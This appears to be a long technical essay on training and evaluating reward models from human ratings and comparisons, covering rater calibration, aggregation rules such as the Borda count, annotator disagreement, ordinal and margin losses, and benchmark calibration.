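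Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which cancel when the same person scores every response to a prompt. Since a rater's line almost always slopes upward, the correction didn't change which of two responses the model expected that person to prefer, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. I therefore expect a smaller benefit for the policy than for the predicted scores. However, Raj reports an experiment in which the policy collapsed with the uncorrected reward but not with the corrected one. This may partly reflect the scale of the rewards, since shrinking every gap between rewards has the same effect as raising β.

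Another approach gives each rater a reliability k. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the probability that the rater prefers y to y′ becomes

σ(k · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

A careless rater gets a k near zero and so has little influence. But a thoughtful critic of C could also look unreliable, because the model assumes that all raters share one reward and treats any departure from it as rater error.

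### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Most developers train a reward model on all raters' comparisons without recording who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when this context is missing, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another response from the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward.

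To see what this does to C and D, add a response E that everyone gives a 3.

| | Against C | Against D | Against E | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C wins | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| D wins | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| E wins | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

With only C and D in the pool, C gets the higher reward. With E added, D's reward is about 0.53 higher than C's, although no rater has changed their mind about either response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a version of the Borda count that weights each competing response by how often the developer samples it. By that formula, D overtakes C once E makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses. So the ranking depends partly on which model wrote the alternatives.

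Near-duplicates make this worse, because a language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. Ten paraphrases of E count as ten separate responses for D to beat. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, though the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

When the pool is varied, the Borda count tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

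Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same order as the mean of people's private opinions if opinions vary in the same way around each response's mean. C and D don't meet that condition because opinions of C vary widely and opinions of D don't vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Mentioning the grants would help a few students a great deal and bother the rest slightly, so it has the higher average benefit. But the comparisons record only that most people prefer the answer that leaves the grants out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

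The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Raters who favor C could put it back in first place by claiming to prefer E to D, which would cut D's count to 45%. Paid annotators rarely have much to gain from this, but users and organized groups might.

Halpern and colleagues discuss an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. Majorities prefer C to both D and E, so the policy would always give C, whether or not E is added. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the policy mixes the three. Nash learning solves the problem with the pool, but 45% of people would still get a response they would rate 1.

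### Why annotators disagree

Developers could safely average raters' judgments if most disagreements were mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgments in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of responses. It counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were disputed, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the disputed samples that Nvidia had left out of the original release.

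The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and labeled the causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

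Even the disputes over errors did not always come from careless annotators, because people can differ over how much an error matters. Labeling the disputes required judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But length and format were common enough reasons for disputes that taste clearly causes a large share of them.

Standard reward models treat these disputes much as they treat agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between its rewards for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most of them rated the pair a tie. Training a policy on those rewards would push it toward one side of a dispute almost as strongly as toward a response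 that annotators agreed was better.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of possible rewards for each response. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss when a rater prefers y to y′ is

−log Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that wins unpredictably gets a large s. In the other version, the model predicts a probability for each of several reward levels. This suits C better, because a normal distribution with C's mean and standard deviation peaks at 3.2, a score nobody gave.

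They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The reward models' input did not show which criterion the rater had used. The "jailbreak rate" below is how often a model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
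| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, scored by its 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution raised the jailbreak rate when the researchers used its mean. Using the 1st percentile lowered it, because that penalizes any response that might be terrible by one of the two standards. For C and D, that rule would pick D. However, the test involved two sets of instructions, and ordinary differences in taste may be harder to detect.

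Zhang and colleagues tested similar models on real disagreements. Their best model for detecting disputes predicts the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. C would get 0.25, the highest possible value, and D would get 0. On HelpSteer2, this model ranked a disputed pair above an undisputed one 65% of the time, compared with 48 to 49% for standard reward models and 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to choose which pairs people should review, but not to handle them automatically. The model was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences than a Bradley-Terry model (65.9% vs. 68.3%). A model that predicted a mean and a standard deviation was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model (68.4%), but ranked the disputed pair higher only 58% of the time.

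*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human scores for a single response often form clusters. It also reports that its reward model's predicted score distributions are more likely to have several peaks when people disagree more.

Comparisons alone may not contain enough information to fit these models. If C beats D 55% of the time, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or there may be two camps that firmly disagree. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from an even split, but two per person can under certain conditions. The simplest second comparison is the same question again, as in the re-scoring test, because only people in firm camps would reliably repeat their choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds rough quality labels to the comparisons. These labels fix the scale of μ and s,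 which comparisons can't determine because doubling every μ and s leaves the loss above unchanged.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

If the developer knew who liked C, they could give C to its fans and D to everyone else. The average score would then be 4.55, compared with 4 from giving everyone D. But a critic who gets C by mistake gives it a 1, so the developer has to guess correctly more than 71% of the time, for fans and critics alike, to do better than giving everyone D.

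Demographic groups seem too crude a basis for guessing how someone will rate. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's. But agreement on toxicity within each demographic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect, so much of the disagreement was between people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics. Raj tested six characteristics of raters in the PRISM data, including age, education and political views. Only gender had a clear effect on how raters used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets.

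Personalized reward models learn from each person's own choices instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modeling, in which everyone shares a small set of basic reward functions and each person has a short list of weights on them. One function might reward brevity and another detail. Once the developer has trained the shared functions, fitting the weights for a new person takes very few comparisons. *PRISM-X* (2026) personalizes the policy itself by learning a short set of numbers for each user from that user's ratings.

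In its tests on summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reserves 50 comparisons from each new person for adapting the reward model. Most users may not provide even a few, since they rarely click a thumb or heart icon.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does not need raters' identities. It trains a small set of reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of people who prefer that response. For C and D, about 55% of the functions would score C higher. The developer can train a policy on each function, but still has to decide which user gets which policy.

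### Dropping or keeping disputed items

The case for dropping disputed items is strongest in tests, because there is no right answer to grade against when people are split. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on items where people agree. They used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to answer or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer, so a chatbot with a stricter refusal policy would lose points for following it.

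Dropping disputed items is riskier in training because the reward model will score similar responses anyway. If the developer removes every pair that includes C, the model has to infer C's reward from other responses, which may have pleased only one camp. The filter also removes more examples on some subjects than on others. In MultiPref, it would remove many of the examples about refusals.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways to prepare toxicity ratings for training. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini and averaged across seven models.

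| Treatment of ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement discarded most of the data, and keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as averaging did. A fairer comparison is between averaging and using one rating, since both leave one label per response. Averaging did better, but it would have even if all the disagreement were random error. The experiment is good evidence against requiring full agreement and weaker evidence that disagreement is meaningful. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents its raters better.

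A soft label keeps the split in the training data. For C against D, the label is 0.55, while a majority label would be 1, as if everyone had chosen C. Training on each vote separately has the same effect. Both methods prevent overconfidence but don't reveal the two camps. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every vote, the models became less decisive even on pairs where annotators agreed, and they were no better at detecting disputes.

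Keeping every vote is therefore a sensible default for training, with separate rewards for groups or individuals when the developer can tell users apart reliably. Neither is enough if the policy still gives everyone the same answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse raters can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. When raters disagree because a request is ambiguous, the policy could ask what the user meant or answer both interpretations.

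### The value judgment in the rule

Suppose C becomes more popular, so that 75% of raters give it a 5 and 25% give it a 1. Its mean is now 4, the same as D's. A majority vote strongly favors C, but a rule based on the worst-off person's score favors D. Multiplying people's scores instead of adding them also favors D, and Halpern and colleagues describe this rule as a way to favor broad approval. More ratings won't show which rule is right, because choosing a rule means deciding how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that before fitting a model, someone has to decide whether it should estimate an average preference, a group's, an individual's or some robust combination.

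The reasons for the low scores should affect that decision. If C's critics find it too wordy, letting the majority win does little harm. If they are doctors who noticed a dangerous dose, the 5s are mistakes and should not prevail under any voting rule. For requests that some people consider unsafe, a developer might train the model to refuse whenever any rater objects, which in effect gives each rater a veto.

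The rule also applies only to the people who gave ratings, so C's 55% could be a minority among all users if its fans were more likely to respond. Developers should therefore keep individual scores, with anonymous rater IDs, as well as the combined label, so that they can change the rule without collecting new data. Outsiders could not study the disagreements in HelpSteer2 until Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations.

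## Training on graded labels

Even if a developer keeps every individual score, the training loss determines the distance between two labels, and therefore how much the raters' use of the scale affects the reward. Squared error uses the numerical differences between scores as the distances. With strength labels, the developer can set the distances by hand or estimate them from the data.

### Squared error on ratings

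Squared error treats every step on the rating scale as equal. In the earlier example of a rater with narrow cut points, raising the private judgment s from 0 to 1 added 0.89 points to the average rating, while raising s from 2 to 3 added 0.30. A reward model trained on those ratings learns those gaps. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7,300 in the first case and 20 in the second, although quality improves by the same amount in both.

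Unequal steps between scores can also put responses in the wrong order. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced produces reversals that more data can't fix. Suppose all raters have cut points at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their judgments of one response center on 2 with the usual amount of noise, and their judgments of another center on 2.3 with twice as much noise. The second response is better on average, but its mean score is 3.84, below the first one's 3.95. Raters who love the second response can't score it above 5, while those who dislike it can still give it low scores.

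Real disagreement is a separate problem. Response C got a 5 from 55% of raters and a 1 from the other 45%, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 3.2. The average squared error at 3.2 is still about 4, but the policy is trained only on the 3.2.

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward, their reward model built from users' follow-up messages, with an ordinal loss for single ratings. For each level k below the top, the model predicts the probability that the rating y is above k. The loss is

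−Σ log P(y > k) over the levels below y, − Σ log(1 − P(y > k)) over the rest

On a five-point scale, a rating of 4 tells the model that the answer is "yes" for levels 1, 2 and 3 and "no" for level 4. Nothing in this loss assumes that the levels are equally spaced. However, the reward is

R = 1 + Σ P(y > k)

which is the expected rating. With enough data, this is the mean again, so C would still get 3.2, and the equal steps return when the developer turns the probabilities into a reward. WildReward's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than ArmoRM's did, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points compared with 8.8. But Peng and colleagues don't report a version trained with squared error on the same data, so the loss may not be the reason.

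A developer could avoid assuming equal steps between scores by using the private judgment s from the ordered logit model as the reward. This still wouldn't represent the two camps. With cut points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the best-fitting s for C is about 1.5, and the most probable score under the model is then 4, although no rater gave C a 4.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible score instead. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a score drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. If C has 55% of its probability on 5 and 45% on 1, while D is always a 4 and E always a 3, then C beats each of them 55% of the time, and D always beats E. These are the results in the earlier example, which no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce.

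Comparisons don't determine the scores, because splitting C between 5 and 2 would fit the comparisons equally well. The paper therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to some of the data, which raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The loss pushes the winner's predicted scores toward the top of the scale and the loser's toward the bottom, so it could polarize predictions for responses that differ only slightly. The best version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of similar size, but the two started from different language models.

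### Margins, weights and soft labels

Strength labels raise the same question of distance. According to Lambert, most developers avoid it by recording only which response won.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report introduced a margin. If Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one, the loss is

−log σ(Δ − m)

Meta tried setting the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. It also tried margins a third as large.

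For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm:

−m · log σ(Δ)

This scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model each "much better" pair three times and each "slightly better" pair once.

Soft labels instead turn each strength into a probability p that the preferred response is better:

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

Typical values of p are 0.95 for the strongest label, then 0.85 and 0.75 for the next two. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) generalizes this to labels that take any set of values between 0 and 1. The best-fitting reward gap depends on the average label, so it is correct only if that average equals the share of people who prefer the response.

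All three methods go wrong in different ways when raters overuse "much better". Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1. Training with the margin loss gives a gap of 1.6 if all the raters, whichever response they prefer, call the difference slight, and 3.5 if they all call it large. With β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies A's odds by about 5 in the first case and 35 in the second, even though the same raters prefer A in both.

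The scaled loss learns a reward gap of 1 in both cases because equal weights cancel. They don't cancel when one side uses stronger labels. If 40% of raters call A much better and 60% call B slightly better, A's votes carry twice the total weight of B's. The model then learns a gap of 0.7 in A's favor, while unweighted votes would give 0.4 in B's favor. This is reasonable if the raters who prefer A care more, but misleading if they just use "much better" more freely.

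With soft labels, the reward gap for a unanimous pair is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "much better". Overusing "much better" can therefore widen the gap, but only to 2.9.

Wang and colleagues argue that margins can also disturb predictions that are already right. If the model ranks a "much better" pair correctly by 1 point, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If it ranks the pair wrongly by 3 points, the margin loss is 6.0 and the scaled loss is 9.1. The scaled loss gives more weight to serious mistakes.

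Margins can also polarize the reward. In Meta's tests, the rewards split into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made the split stronger. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. The large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it on the closest pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with the large margins and to 63.0% with the small ones. Lambert reports that Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with scaling.

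Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same data.

| Loss | RewardBench, trained on comparisons only | RewardBench, trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| No strength | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss came first both times, by about one or two standard errors. The advantage disappeared when the three losses were used to train chatbots directly with Direct Preference Optimization. AlpacaEval scores were 40.4 for the loss that ignores preference strength, 41.1 for the loss with margins and 41.0 for the scaled loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7.

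Some methods don't assign a fixed number to each label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates the strength of each preference and uses it to set the margin. On pairs with strong preferences, margins helped little on their own but more when combined with soft labels.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the model's current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. The labels therefore don't depend on what each rater means by "much better", just as comparing two responses removes differences in how leniently raters score. However, someone has to judge two pairs together.

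### An ordinal loss with learned cut points

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the distances by applying the ordered logit model to the reward gap Δ, which treats the gap a rater perceives as Δ plus noise. HelpSteer2-Preference has seven labels, from −3 to 3 with 0 for a tie, so there are six cut points. In the symmetric version, the three negative cut points mirror the positive ones, c₁, c₂ and c₃.

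A rater says "much better" if the perceived gap is above c₃, and "better" if it is between c₂ and c₃. So

P(much better) = 1 − σ(c₃ − Δ)

P(better) = σ(c₃ − Δ) − σ(c₂ − Δ)

The other labels follow the same pattern. The loss is the negative log probability of the label the rater chose, and training adjusts the reward model and the cut points together. Cut points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a gap of 1 give the following results.

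| Label | Perceived gap | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Above 3 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 | 2.85 |
| Much worse | Below −3 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

For "much better", the strongest label, the ordinal loss equals the margin loss with a margin of 3, because 1 − σ(3 − Δ) = σ(Δ − 3). This margin comes from the data. The losses for weaker labels also penalize gaps that are too large. If a rater calls a difference slight and the model's gap is 4, the ordinal loss is 3.07, while the margin loss is 0.05.

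Learned cut points can correct for a habit all raters share. Suppose the true gap is 1 and everyone's cut points move halfway to zero, to ±0.25, ±0.75 and ±1.5. The share of "much better" labels then rises from 12% to 38%. The table shows the gap a model would learn with each loss from unlimited labels. The first four drop ties, and the ordinal loss uses cut points already learned from other pairs.

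| Loss | Original cut points | Cut points half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| No strength | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Margin | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Scaled | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Soft labels | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ordinal | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the ordinal loss recovers the true gap in both cases. But when A's fans and B's fans both overuse "much better", the gaps learned with the other losses change by only about 7 to 15%, and a developer can offset a uniform stretch of the reward by raising β. Overuse does more damage when it is uneven, such as when only A's fans do it.

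Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every cut point that lies on the wrong side of the gap. As printed, its formula gives "slightly better" the same target range as a tie. That may be a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the experiments understate how well this loss works.

### Why the cut points need a penalty

Without some restriction, the model can lower the ordinal loss by scaling up its scores and cut points together. If two responses' scores differ by 1 and the label is "slightly better", which covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, the loss is 1.41. Doubling the gap and the cut points lowers it to 0.77, and multiplying them by ten instead lowers it to 0.01, although the model has learned nothing new about the responses.

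Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the correct range, scaling up the rewards and cut points together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Human labels are too noisy for a simple model to fit perfectly, but a large network can come close by memorizing them. In the paper's run without a penalty, the cut points and rewards kept growing throughout training.

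To keep the cut points small, the researchers add λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss. The rewards then have to stay on a matching scale. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. At 0.1, the cut points sometimes stayed still for a while and then jumped, so the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during a jump.

Because λ affects the size of the rewards, a developer who switches to this loss should tune β again.

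### Results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on the strength labels from HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, starting from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows average RewardBench scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
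| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | **0.843** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | **0.807** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | **0.764** |

The symmetric ordinal loss performed best in three of the six settings. On RM-Bench, it outperformed all three alternatives in four settings. Averaged over the settings, it scored just under two points higher than the best alternative on RewardBench and one point higher on RM-Bench. Letting the positive and negative cut points differ usually made the results worse.

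The results favor the ordinal loss, 0.843 to 0.802, but this lead is uncertain because each score comes from a single training run. Afsharrad and colleagues later added increasing amounts of mild noise to the labels in the same setting, and the scores were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846. Since the scores didn't follow the amount of noise, chance may account for much of their spread, which is almost as large as the lead. The main comparison also omits the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so it doesn't show how much the strength labels helped.

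The model was only moderately good at predicting preference strength. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The higher figures in the paper's main text, about 55% and 85%, are validation results from HelpSteer3-Preference.

The ordinal model clearly beats a baseline that always predicts a tie. That baseline would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, because ties make up about 22% of the HelpSteer2-Preference labels and slight preferences in either direction make up another 33%.

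The margin, scaled and soft-label losses do not learn cut points, so Afsharrad and colleagues froze models trained with these losses and fitted cut points to their reward gaps. The best of these models predicted 16.1% of labels exactly and 48.7% within one level. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn its rewards and cut points together. However, they fitted the cut points on the same pairs used to train the reward models, and a model usually separates pairs it has already seen more widely than new ones. The margin model was within one level on 77.8% of the training pairs. Fitting the cut points on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

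### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal loss makes a reward model's mistakes less severe. They measure severity by the error margin, which is the difference between the two rewards when the model scores the wrong response higher. On RewardBench, the average error margin was 3.83 with the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.50 with the ordinal loss, a drop of 87%.

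This comparison uses raw rewards, so it doesn't correct for a difference in scale. The penalty on the cut points keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. In a similar run on HelpSteer3-Preference, they settled between roughly −2 and 2 on evaluation data. The ordinary loss has no such penalty, and its rewards can become very large. Wang and colleagues' best model, which used the scaled loss, assigned rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 to RewardBench responses. They also found that more than one pass through the data caused overfitting, while Afsharrad and colleagues' main experiments used eight passes.

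If the ordinary model's rewards were 7.6 times as spread out as the ordinal model's, scale alone would explain the whole 87% drop. The largest error margins also fell by a factor of about eight, from 20 to 2.5, as expected from a change of scale. The ordinal model may still be better calibrated, but showing this would require dividing each model's error margins by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs. Scale can't explain the drop in errors from 433 to 282.

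### When raters differ from one another

Shared cut points can't correct for differences between raters. Suppose one group of raters has cut points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and judges only poems, while another has cut points half as wide and judges only code. If the model's fitted cut points are midway between the two, a true gap of 1 between two responses becomes about 0.8 for poems and 1.4 for code. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by about 5 for poems and 16 for code. Raising β for both would not remove that difference.

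In their label-noise experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved each affected label up or down one step at random. They describe this noise as a systematic shift, meant to imitate annotators who consistently overrate or underrate the strength of a preference, but because the direction was random, the shift was neither shared by all raters nor consistent for any one rater. The noise also never reversed a preference, since a "slightly better" could become a tie or a "better" but not a "slightly worse". The results show that the loss tolerates random one-step errors, which is useful but much easier than tolerating consistent bias or reversed preferences.

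The many-facet Rasch model in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* corrects only for each rater's severity, which already cancels in comparisons. What remains is how wide a rater's cut points are. A simple version for comparisons would set rater j's cut points to

a_j · c_k + b_j

where a_j is the rater's width and b_j is any lean toward the first or second response shown. This adds two numbers per rater instead of six. All raters would still share one reward function, and the policy would never see the cut points.

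Fitting a_j and b_j requires a stable ID for each rater and several labels from each. As with the Rasch model, raters also have to judge some of the same pairs. The estimates should be pulled toward the average rater's, as in Raj's method. That method did worse than no personal correction when it had only about three ratings per person. Cut points would probably need more labels per person than Raj's method needs ratings, because a seven-level label carries less information than a score out of 100.

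Raj's results also suggest that such a correction could affect training. When he relabeled PRISM comparisons with corrected rewards and trained new policies on them, accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But his method fits straight lines and does not yet work for ordered labels. On MultiPref, a formula based on pilot data predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Pulling estimates toward the average also erases some of what is distinctive about people who gave few ratings.

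Many public datasets don't allow any of this. The main labels in HelpSteer2-Preference are rounded averages of three annotators' choices, so each label mixes their cut points. When the individual labels are gone, the next best protection is to assign raters to topics and models at random.

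## Testing the reward model for leftover distortion

After correcting the data and choosing a loss, a developer needs to find out how much distortion remains, preferably before training a policy on the reward. A reward model can score well on a benchmark, the usual check, and still be badly distorted.

### What pairwise benchmarks measure

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench give the reward model two responses to the same prompt and measure how often it scores the better one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using one correct response and three wrong ones, with mostly new prompts from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

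Accuracy of this kind depends only on the order of the rewards. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 3. A reward model that stretches the top of the scale might score them 1, 2 and 8 and still have perfect accuracy. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the best response 67% of the time under the true rewards and 99.7% of the time under the stretched ones.

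Pairwise accuracy also doesn't change if the model adds a different constant to the scores for each prompt. The optimal policy doesn't change either, but these constants matter to a developer who uses one cutoff to filter responses to many prompts.

Compressing the gaps between rewards can be as harmful as stretching them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated an existing reward model as the true reward, then made a copy that ranked responses in the same order but gave them closer scores. A policy trained on this perfectly accurate copy improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models, which correctly ranked at most 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. Rewards learned from J-shaped ratings could have the same problem, because they barely separate the good responses that a capable policy mostly produces.

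One part of RewardBench 2 tests the gaps between a reward model's scores. It uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 on this part, which has only 102 prompts.

Benchmark scores are still useful for predicting how well a reward model chooses among responses. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses, the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies when the reward model and the policy shared a base model and training prompts. The policies were much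 worse when either of these differed.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also found that accuracy correlated more strongly with the results of best-of-n (rank correlation 0.75) than with those of reinforcement learning (0.61). They varied their reward models by randomly flipping training labels, so the correlation may be even weaker when the errors are systematic. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar scores on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs.

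### Agreement with randomly chosen users

The next test compares the reward model's predictions with scores from the random sample of users described earlier. Held-out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't replace this sample, because they have the same selection bias as the training data.

The developer should measure the reward model's error for each kind of response as well as overall. If each of two styles has 500 scores and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between the two average errors has a standard error of about 0.08 points. A bias of 0.2 points toward one style would usually show up. Randomly choosing which style each user sees keeps differences between prompts from affecting the result.

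If the model predicts volunteered scores well but overrates one style in the random sample, selection is the likely cause, and the developer should recheck the response rates. If it predicts both kinds of scores badly, it may just need more data. No model can match individual users perfectly, so the developer should also measure how often two users agree about the same response.

### Calibration of the gaps

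A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two rewards correctly predicts how often the higher-scoring response is better. To test this for WildReward, Peng and colleagues used half of the normal-difficulty pairs in RM-Bench to fit a formula that converts gaps into probabilities, then checked the formula on the other half. The average error of 2.8 percentage points mentioned earlier comes from this test. About half of the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and WildReward was right on 87% of them. Its overall accuracy was 77 to 78%, so it must have been right on less than 70% of the rest.

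Fitting the formula first removes any uniform stretch, which is reasonable because the developer can offset it by changing β. (The error margins reported for ordinal models need the same kind of rescaling.) But the stretch may not be uniform. In the earlier example of a rater with narrow cut points, the same difference in quality produced a gap of 0.89 between middling responses and 0.30 between good ones. Suppose the test has equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, and the developer multiplies every gap by the single number that fits best, about 1.4. The model then predicts that people will choose the better response about 77% of the time for middling pairs and 60% for good pairs, when the true figure is 73% for both.

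The developer should check calibration separately for good, middling and poor responses. Overconfidence in the middle and underconfidence at the top suggest that the distortion comes from how raters use the scale, and the remedy is a different rating format or loss function. Overconfidence on pairs that divide people suggests that it comes from disagreement, so the developer should revisit how the labels combine raters' judgments. Finding such pairs requires several people's judgments of each pair, which benchmarks with a single correct answer don't provide.

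Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. They collected 948 responses from held-out WildChat conversations, each labeled positive or negative based on the user's next message. They then measured how often each reward model scored a positive response above a negative one, whichever conversations the two came from. WildReward did significantly better than the conventional reward models.

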